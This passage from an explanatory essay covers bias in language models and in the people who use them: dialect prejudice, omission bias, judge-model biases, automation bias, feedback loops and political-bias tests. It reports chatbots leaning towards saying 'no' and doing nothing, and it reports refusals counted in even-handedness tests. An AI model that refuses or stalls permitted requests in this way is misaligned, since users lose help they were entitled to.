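| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

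The Claude result is the clearest because it compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The GPT row compares two models, which may differ in other ways too. Still, the table shows that a single score can mislead, because the same model can look strongly or mildly biased depending on a setting.

People's considered answers are usually more egalitarian than their quick ones, and the effect of reasoning on models could be seen as a parallel. Apsel and Jones tested this with words that carry no stereotype. "Cause", for example, is neutral but tends to appear near words for bad things, such as damage and illness, while "restore" tends to appear near words for good things. Like people, the models linked words of the first kind with unpleasant words and words of the second kind with pleasant ones. Reasoning didn't significantly reduce these associations in any of the models, so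 it doesn't seem to replace association with deliberation in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may instead bring in values that developers emphasised in training, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause".

Khanna and colleagues gave people and a model the same test, which avoided the problem of comparing two different tests. They showed 283 American adults and GPT-5 pairs of photographs, asked which person was more likely to earn more, and compared the choices with official earnings data. The people greatly underestimated Asian Americans' earnings. GPT-5's biases were stronger than the people's, and it severely underestimated the earnings of every group of women.

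The standard here is a fact about the world, but the form of the question may explain part of GPT-5's result. Suppose the man earns more in 60% of man-woman pairs. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should choose the man every time, even though the woman earns more in 40%. Depending on how researchers score the choices, this strategy could look like an extreme underestimate of women's earnings.

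### Doing nothing and saying no

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared this bias in people and models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that their first study tested 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did.

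The difference was very large in questions about helping others. In one example, a roommate needs help while you are on an important call, so helping means leaving the call. In another version, the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with the roommate, so helping means staying. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

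Cheung and colleagues found a second pattern in everyday dilemmas based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They reversed the questions so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Reversing a question should reverse the answer. People's answers departed from this by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The models' answers departed from it by between 9.8 and 33.7 points and leaned towards "no". This lean isn't an exaggerated human habit, because people tend to say "yes" whatever the truth, as Bhatt and Ivanova note in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*.

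A preference for doing nothing is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a badly injured deer and a friend who could kill it to end its suffering. The first two questions below follow the paper's, and the other two reverse the wording.

| Situation | Question | What "no" means | What happens to the deer |
|---|---|---|---|
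| The friend is waiting | Will you have your friend kill it? | Doing nothing | It goes on suffering |
| The friend is about to kill it | Will you stop your friend? | Doing nothing | It dies |
| The friend is waiting | Will you leave things as they are? | Acting | It dies |
| The friend is about to kill it | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Acting | It goes on suffering |

A model that always prefers doing nothing answers the four questions no, no, yes, yes. A model that says "no" to everything answers no four times, and a model that consistently favors putting the deer out of its misery answers yes, no, no, yes. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers to the first pair of questions as omission bias, so their measure can't distinguish the first two models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, similarly notes that the verdict, the answer word and its printed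 position coincide in a yes/no question, so flipping the question once cannot separate them.

With that qualification, Lee and colleagues found large differences between models on 218 pairs of questions. In each of three model families, the larger version less often answered "no" to both questions in a pair. The rate fell from 49.1% in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to 11.0% in the 70-billion-weight version, and from 27.4% to 16.5% between two sizes of the newer Qwen3.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3%, but recommended acting in both situations 22.7% of the time. These cases were deliberately difficult, as the researchers kept only scenarios on which simulated adherents of different moral theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% for these scenarios, compared with 17% for a random sample of all their scenarios.

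The two patterns are inconsistent by different standards. Saying "no" both to a question and to its exact reverse is inconsistent on any moral view, because the situation and the options haven't changed. Doing nothing in both of Lee and colleagues' situations is inconsistent only if outcomes are all that matters. Someone who thinks people are more responsible for what they do than for what they allow could refuse both to order the killing and to prevent it, so psychologists who call this pattern a bias are taking a side in a long-running ethical dispute.

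### Judging people by their dialect

Other experiments change a text's dialect but keep its meaning. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models had a covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* reports that the models produced words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent" when asked about Black people. When given text in the dialect, with no mention of race, they described its author with words such as "suspicious" and "ignorant". The models were also more likely to suggest that speakers of the dialect hold less prestigious jobs, be convicted of crimes or be sentenced to death.

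Training on human ratings widened the gap between models' statements about Black people and their judgements of African American English. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Hofmann attributes the gap to the people who train and test models, who were apparently unaware of covert racism and hadn't looked for it.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University extended this work in a study that won a best paper award at the AIES conference on AI and ethics in October 2026. They adapted the matched guise technique from the 1960s, in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker using different accents. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). Ten models then judged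 each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, producing over half a million scores. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

Comparing the Nigerian varieties helps separate the effects of race and prestige. African American Vernacular English differs from Standard American English both in the race people associate with it and in its prestige, so a lower score in earlier comparisons could reflect either. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin differ in prestige but come from the same country. If a model gives lower scores only to Pidgin, race is a poor explanation of the difference.

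In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah explains that they call the bias covert because nobody mentions race to the models, and because it lies in the probabilities of words rather than in the text a model writes. For example, a model might give "reliable" a probability of 0.2% after a sentence in Standard American English and 0.1% after the same sentence in Pidgin. It would rarely write the word in either case, so someone reading its answers could easily miss the twofold difference.

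Abdullah and Orji argue that any difference must come from the dialect, since the meaning is the same. That seems right, but a written dialect also suggests how formal the occasion is, so a model may partly be judging the writer for being casual. A tenant rejected for that reason would still be harmed just as much. Speech experiments can avoid this problem by having everyone read the same script. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Accent bias* that models from Google and OpenAI still scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian ones in a University of Washington study of this kind.

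When "covert" describes a model in these experiments, it means that the prompt never names the group and that the difference may not be visible in the answer. People who hide a prejudice know about it and have a reason to hide it, but the term needn't imply either of these about a model.

### Models as judges

Developers now often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Some of the resulting errors have no obvious human counterpart. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the order, from selection bias, a preference for a label such as "A". Statisticians use "selection bias" to mean that a sample differs systematically from the population. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and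 "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld.

To detect position bias, a developer can show the judge model each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The verdict should be the same both times, because swapping two answers doesn't change which is better. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Using each order equally often cancels out the bias on average.

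Gigerenzer's argument could justify position bias in some settings. The first result of a good search engine is usually the best, so preferring it is a sensible shortcut. But when a developer has shuffled the answers, their order carries no information and the shortcut can only do harm.

A preference for length is harder to assess, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. It becomes an error when the extra words add nothing. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues used an automatic test to compare a GPT-4 model's answers with its own ordinary ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be verbose. Some of the short answers may have been worse, but asking for more words probably didn't make the model that much better.

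Judges may also favour text like their own. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between comparable items, such as products, one described by a person and the other by a language model. On average, the models chose the item with the model-written description more often than people did. Human choices serve as the standard because the model-written descriptions could simply be better. That standard is reasonable for products, which sellers describe to persuade people, but would be less convincing for a mathematical proof, where people might overlook a flaw that a model notices.

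A model can favour a text without recognising who wrote it, so this preference isn't necessarily favouritism towards its own kind. The model's training may have rewarded a certain style, which then shows up both in what it writes and in what it rates highly. A person who wrote in the same style would also get higher ratings.

### Whether the same answer needs the same process

The main objection to using psychological terms for models is that the same output can come from different processes. The Implicit Association Test measures a person's bias by how long they take to press a key. A language model has no comparable reaction time, and in Bai and colleagues' task its bias is measured from the words it writes, such as "Ben" after "management". Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly. By "implicit" they mean that the measurement is indirect, and they don't claim that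 anything in the model is unconscious. On this reading, "implicitly biased but explicitly unbiased" means only that a model does well on one test and badly on another.

There is also direct evidence that omission bias has different origins in models and people. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text showed neither a strong omission bias nor a lean towards "no". The same was true of Centaur, a version trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both patterns strongly. If the models had absorbed omission bias from human writing, the first version should have had it too, so the chatbot seems to have acquired it during later training.

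A bias can be defined by its pattern of inputs and outputs. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* takes this view, arguing that models lack true cognition but can functionally mirror human tendencies. Johnson's functional account of bias builds on the same idea, and she argues that even people's biases needn't be stored as beliefs. Her toy program predicts who is bad with computers by taking a majority vote among the most similar past cases, so it can label older people as bad with computers without containing any rule about them. Johnson thinks some human biases work like this, so Ms. O might treat women unfairly without having any stereotype, conscious or unconscious, that a psychologist could find.

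The reply answers the claim that a model can't be biased because it has no mind, but the pattern has to cover more than one test. People and chatbots both favour inaction in moral dilemmas, yet people lean towards answering "yes", while the chatbots in Cheung and colleagues' study leaned towards "no". Someone who looked only at the dilemmas would conclude that they had the same bias and wrongly predict the chatbots' answers to other yes/no questions.

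How much the process matters depends on what someone wants to know. A company that uses a model to assign workshops can check the assignments to see whether Julia always gets the weddings. A developer who wants to change the model also needs to know where the bias comes from. Omission bias, for example, could come from the human writing the model learned from, but Cheung and colleagues' comparison suggests looking for the cause in the chatbot training instead.

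## People who rely on a model's output

If a manager can overrule the model that gives Julia the wedding workshop, checking the model's assignments won't show who ends up running the workshop. The manager can remove a bias or add one. When selectors mark women 8 points too low and a model learns their marks, a committee that knows about the error can add the 8 points back and decide fairly, even though the model is biased. But suppose a model recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 equally qualified women for interview. A manager who accepts all the recommended men but only 40 of the women creates a difference that wasn't in the model's recommendations.

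### From output to decision

Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives a defendant a 35% risk of reoffending. If that is above the threshold the court has set, the judge may see only the words "high risk". *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, points out that choosing the threshold is a question of values, which data can't settle. A judge who sees only the label may think the defendant will probably reoffend, although 65 in 100 defendants with this score would not. Some lists of sources of bias call this kind of misreading "interpretation bias".

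The judge then weighs the score against the rest of the file and detains or releases the defendant. If the court records only the decision, nobody can later tell whether a harsh outcome came from the score, the judge's reading of it or something else in the file. A model trained on those records would learn the combined effect of all three.

When the advice is a number, psychologists measure its weight by how far a person moves towards it:

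weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the advice and 1 if they copied it.

### Too much trust and too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency "to overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a user misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

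Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested for errors of commission. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. In each session the experts had limited time for half the images. The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after bad advice. The rate was about 7%, although the AI improved the experts' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these cases more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

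Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert's estimates can differ two weeks apart even without advice, and nobody did the task twice alone for comparison. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did. They call this anchoring bias, meaning that people's judgements move too far towards a number they have seen. But they note that giving well-meant, independent advice a weight of 0.5 is generally reasonable, so nearly equal influence is weak evidence of bias. The reversals are better evidence because each one replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

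Other experiments have produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

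Judges seem to defer less. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations agreed with them 70% of the time, but their error rates for reoffending didn't differ significantly from the control group's. The 70% agreement is also a poor measure of reliance on the tool, because judges would often have made the same decision without it.

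Algorithm aversion, or distrust of algorithms, is the opposite of automation bias. People reject a program's advice even though it is better than their own judgement or they would have accepted it from a person. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining a condition of the gullet disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially likely to change to a wrong answer.

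Such results don't always show a distrust of algorithms in particular. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight experiments in which lay people were more receptive to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Seventy national-security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, but they heavily discounted any advice they got, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement more.

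### Following advice for some people and not others

Users can also rely on a model selectively, following its advice more readily for one group than for another. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues looked for this among hiring and lending professionals. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do a timed addition task and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They trained models on the results, using gender and nationality in the "generic" models but not in the "fair" ones.

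Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Advice from the fair models, which ignored nationality, removed the preference for women but didn't reduce the bias over nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and with their advice the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals followed both kinds of model about equally, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on a generic one might lead them to discriminate. Human oversight therefore didn't prevent the generic models' bias from affecting the choices.

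Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic models more often when the advice matched those preferences. That pattern can arise even if people give all advice the same weight. Suppose a manager picks the German applicant 60% of the time without advice, and a recommendation for either applicant raises that applicant's chances by 10 points. The manager then follows advice to pick the German 70% of the time, but advice to pick the Italian only 50% of the time. The experiment fits this simpler account, because the professionals' preferences influenced their choices no more with AI than without it.

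Evidence from real decisions is mixed. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, in which Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from a tool's advice. But in the hospital data analysed in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, staff acted on software alerts about Black patients at least as often as on alerts about white patients.

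People with no measurable preference can also pick one up from a model's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 participants to choose three of five job applicants, with four minutes for each choice. Two white applicants and two from another racial group had equally good résumés, and the fifth applicant was unqualified, so choosing three qualified applicants always meant favouring one group. Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants favoured each group about equally often. For high-status jobs, they chose a white majority 90% of the time when a simulated AI recommended only the white applicants, and 9% of the time when it recommended only those from the other group. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them.

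Because the researchers matched the résumés so closely, participants may have used the recommendation to break a tie. The effect would probably be smaller if one applicant were clearly better, but recruiters often have to choose between similar applicants.

### Learning a bias from a model

In all these experiments, the advice influenced a decision about the case it addressed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people also judge later cases differently, before they see any advice on them.

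The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again half of them sadder. It classified 65% as more sad.

The network enlarged the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels, but switched enough of them to make 53% "more sad", its bias was only 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Always giving the more common answer produces the fewest errors when the faces don't help predict the label.

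Next, 50 new participants judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the network's was different. More importantly, their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also shifted. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before any trials with the network, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last.

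A chain of people did not have this effect. Participants who had seen the first group's answers then answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and people who interacted with this second group acquired no significant bias. Glickman and Sharot also swapped the descriptions. In the last block, participants who thought the network was a person answered "more sad" 55.3% of the time, and those who thought another person's answers came from an AI did so 54.6% of the time. Both the network's more biased answers and the belief that an AI had produced them therefore seem to have contributed to the effect.

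In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of dots was moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and a biased one that guessed about 25 percentage points too high. The participants' estimates were 0.6 points too high at first and 2.7 points too high when they worked with the biased algorithm. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. In a follow-up with only the biased algorithm, participants' estimates were 5 points too high on average, and the excess grew over time.

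The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85% of the time. Before and after seeing such images, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change. The task has no exact right answer, but fewer than half of American financial managers are men of any race, so the images probably made participants' judgements less accurate.

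### Three rounds of the loop

A simple recurrence shows how such a bias could grow. Let *h* be the people's bias, in points above the correct 50%, and *m* the model's. Training multiplies the people's bias by *a*. When the people then learn from the model, they keep a weight *w* on their own way of judging and give the rest to the model's:

*m*ₜ = *a* × *h*ₜ

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *w* × *h*ₜ + (1 − *w*) × *m*ₜ

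The second line has the same form as the formula that Glickman and Sharot used to combine a participant's estimate of the dots with the algorithm's. With the made-up values *h* = 3, *a* = 2 and *w* = 0.5, three rounds give:

| Round | People's bias before | Model's bias | People's bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 13.5 | 10.1 |

Each round multiplies the people's bias by *w* + (1 − *w*)*a*, which is 1.5 here. The bias grows whenever *a* is above 1 and people give the model any weight, although it can't go past 50 points. With an unbiased model, *a* is 0 and the people's bias halves each round.

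Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once and did not train a second network on the last participants' answers. They say they don't know how long the acquired bias lasts. In the faces experiment, people working alone lost most of their initial bias with practice. If people lost a third of their bias between rounds, the multiplier would be 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, and the bias would stay at 3 points.

### The pair as the bearer

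A person and a model together can have a bias that neither has alone. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70% of patients correctly among both Black and white patients, and a program diagnoses 90% correctly in both groups. The doctor has read that such programs work badly for Black patients, so he follows this one only for white patients. White patients now get the right diagnosis 90% of the time and Black patients 70%. Testing the doctor or the program alone would reveal no difference between the groups.

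The bias in this case belongs to the human-machine pair. "Data bias" and "model bias" can't describe it, because nothing is wrong with the data or the model. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) draws on a similar view from the social study of technology, that fairness is a property of the social system in which people use a technology.

One objection is that the bias is only the user's, since the program was right and the doctor should have listened. That seems correct for the professionals who favoured Germans, since they did so without AI too. It fits the doctor less well, because whether the habit of ignoring the program disadvantages Black patients also depends on how accurate the program is for them. If it had been right for only 50% of Black patients, the same habit would have protected them.

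Users' errors also depend on how a system presents its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. The gain came from a change to the system rather than to its users, but not from presentation alone, because the traffic light gave physicians new information about which advice to doubt.

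Training users may not be enough to protect them from a model's errors. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT advice that contained errors in three of six cases, and the other could consult error-free advice. About 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Because no group worked without AI, part of this gap may reflect the good advice the lower-scoring group missed in those three cases, rather than harm from the bad advice.

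*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* accepts part of the objection, arguing that people who use an algorithm's results should adjust for some biases. But users can adjust only for a bias they know about, and Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. The participants had not necessarily reasoned badly, because it can be rational for people to learn from a system they believe is better than humans at the task.

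## Bias between political viewpoints

Researchers could tell when a pathologist had followed bad advice, because someone can count tumour cells. A person who asks a chatbot whether to abolish the death penalty has nothing similar to check the answer against. Whether executions deter murder is a hard question of fact, but people who agree about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions can still disagree about abolition, because they disagree about what a state may do to a murderer.

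Opinions also differ from social groups in that they can be mistaken. People should get equally good answers whatever their accent, but a chatbot that presented a flat earth and a round one as equally plausible would misinform everyone who asked. Before applying a symmetry standard to viewpoints, someone has to decide which viewpoints are entitled to it, and that decision is often what people are arguing about.

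### Scoring one reply at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, one question is neutral, one leans mildly left, one leans mildly right, and two use angry partisan language. On immigration, the neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The angry liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", while the angry conservative one contains a description of an invasion and a demand for the military.

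A second model grades each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults. The reply may dismiss the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes. It may amplify the slant of the question, or present a political opinion as the answering model's own. It may cover only one side when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer. Or it may refuse to discuss the subject without a good reason. Because the grader compares each reply with a written description of an objective one, a single reply can be judged biased.

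Among older models, the worst average scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the replies that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Angry questions produced the most bias, and angry liberal questions had a larger effect than angry conservative ones. This difference is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative questions don't match. Only the liberal question about the border mentions dying children, so the liberal one may be more provocative.

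OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all replies would equal 10% of the political ones.

### Comparing replies to opposite requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's replies to paired requests from opposing political viewpoints. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One pair, for example, might ask for an essay in favour of one party's healthcare policy and an essay in favour of the other's. A grading model checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail this check. The test also measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views and how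 often the model refuses.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less reliable because the Claude models ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without its usual instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

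The measures also ranked the models differently. Gemini had the highest even-handedness score and Llama the lowest, but Llama acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini. Opus acknowledged them most often, in 46% of replies. That percentage doesn't show whether Opus treated both sides equally. A model that acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies to each side would have the same total as one that did so in 92% of its replies to conservatives and none of its replies to liberals.

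Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading. It agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness on 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But the two models may agree partly because they share a political lean.

### The executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that limits which language models US federal agencies may buy. It sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily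 find out about them.

Whether a model breaks that last rule therefore depends on what its developer intended and disclosed. If a model leans left only because its training text does, the developer hasn't encoded anything on purpose. A developer that deliberately built a conservative chatbot and published its instructions would also seem to satisfy the rule, though perhaps not the requirement that the model be nonpartisan. Neither company's test accounts for intention.

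The order cites incidents instead of measurements. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which is a historical error. In another, a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. This is a paired comparison much like Anthropic's, and the unequal treatment is plain. The order's description of DEI is more contentious because it includes using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A model that accurately explained the Implicit Association Test to someone who asked about hiring could satisfy the first principle but, on a strict reading, breach the second.

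*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) followed in December 2025 as guidance for agencies. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how they trained and tested the model. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

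The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft restored the reference to DEI and dropped the exception for judgements that users prompt or can find out about. It also let the government test models for bias with benchmarks it does not have to disclose. The GSA revised the clause in June after objections from industry. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision removed the reference to DEI again and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a fault before they become liable for the costs of ending a contract.

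The revised ban on partisan judgements lists the methods it covers, including the choice of training data, further training and standing instructions. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this extends the duty to companies that only configure somebody else's model. The benchmarks remained secret, so contractors would not know how the government would measure their models' neutrality. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued a version of the clause in October, before formal rulemaking.

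A separate proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would extend the idea to products for the public. The proposed statement, open for comment until 31 July 2026, would treat undisclosed ideological steering of AI systems as a possible deception of consumers. The FTC would judge a system by what a reasonable customer expects, which it takes to be objectivity and accuracy. A company could avoid a breach by disclosing, clearly and repeatedly, that its system puts other aims first, because this would change what customers expect, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains.

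Supporters see this as a matter of honesty. Elliot (2026), in *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left*, argues that people have a right to know a model's agenda. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, objects that the FTC treats attempts to correct discrimination as ideological bias. Suppose a lender adjusts a model that had marked down Black applicants. The lender has reduced a bias by the standard of equal treatment, but has added one by the standard the NCLC attributes to the FTC. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object instead that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

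### An essay for rent control and an essay against it

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a short persuasive essay in favour of rent control and another asks for one against it. Both essays could draw on the same study. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian examined a 1994 law that extended rent control in San Francisco. They found that the law made tenants in the affected buildings about 20% less likely to move, but also led landlords to cut the supply of rental housing in those buildings by 15%, which probably pushed up rents elsewhere in the city. The table shows pairs of essays that a chatbot might produce.

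| Essay for rent control | Essay against | Equal | Unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words, explains the benefit to tenants | 300 words of slogans about freedom | Length, readiness | Quality |
| 300 persuasive words, falsely claims that landlords added rental homes | 300 persuasive words, cites the 15% fall | Length, quality of writing, readiness | Accuracy |
| 150 words, makes the case for tenants well | 300 words, makes the case about supply equally well | Quality, accuracy, readiness | Length |
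| 300 words summarising both sides fairly | 300 words arguing against, as requested | Length, accuracy | Readiness to do the task |
| Refusal | Refusal | Everything | Nothing |

Counting words would flag only the third pair, which is probably the least objectionable. It would miss the last pair, which is perfectly equal but useless to both users. A fair pair may well differ in length, because explaining how a loss of rental homes raises rents takes more steps than explaining why tenants like to stay where they are.

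The fourth pair shows why it matters whether a grader compares the replies. The fair summary has no obvious fault on its own, and the one-sided essay is what the second user requested, so OpenAI's grader could give both a good score. Anthropic's comparison should catch the difference, because only one user got an essay. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as the grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The fourth pair would breach the executive order's ban on encoded judgements only if the developer had intended the difference.

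If two opposing essays must be equally accurate, one may also have to be weaker. An honest essay arguing that rent control increases the supply of rental homes would be weaker than one arguing that it doesn't, at least with this study as evidence. An essay defending rent control as a whole needn't be weaker, because its writer can concede the point about supply and argue that letting people stay in their homes matters more. Whether the evidence favours one side therefore depends on how narrowly the user frames the question.

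### Tests from 2026

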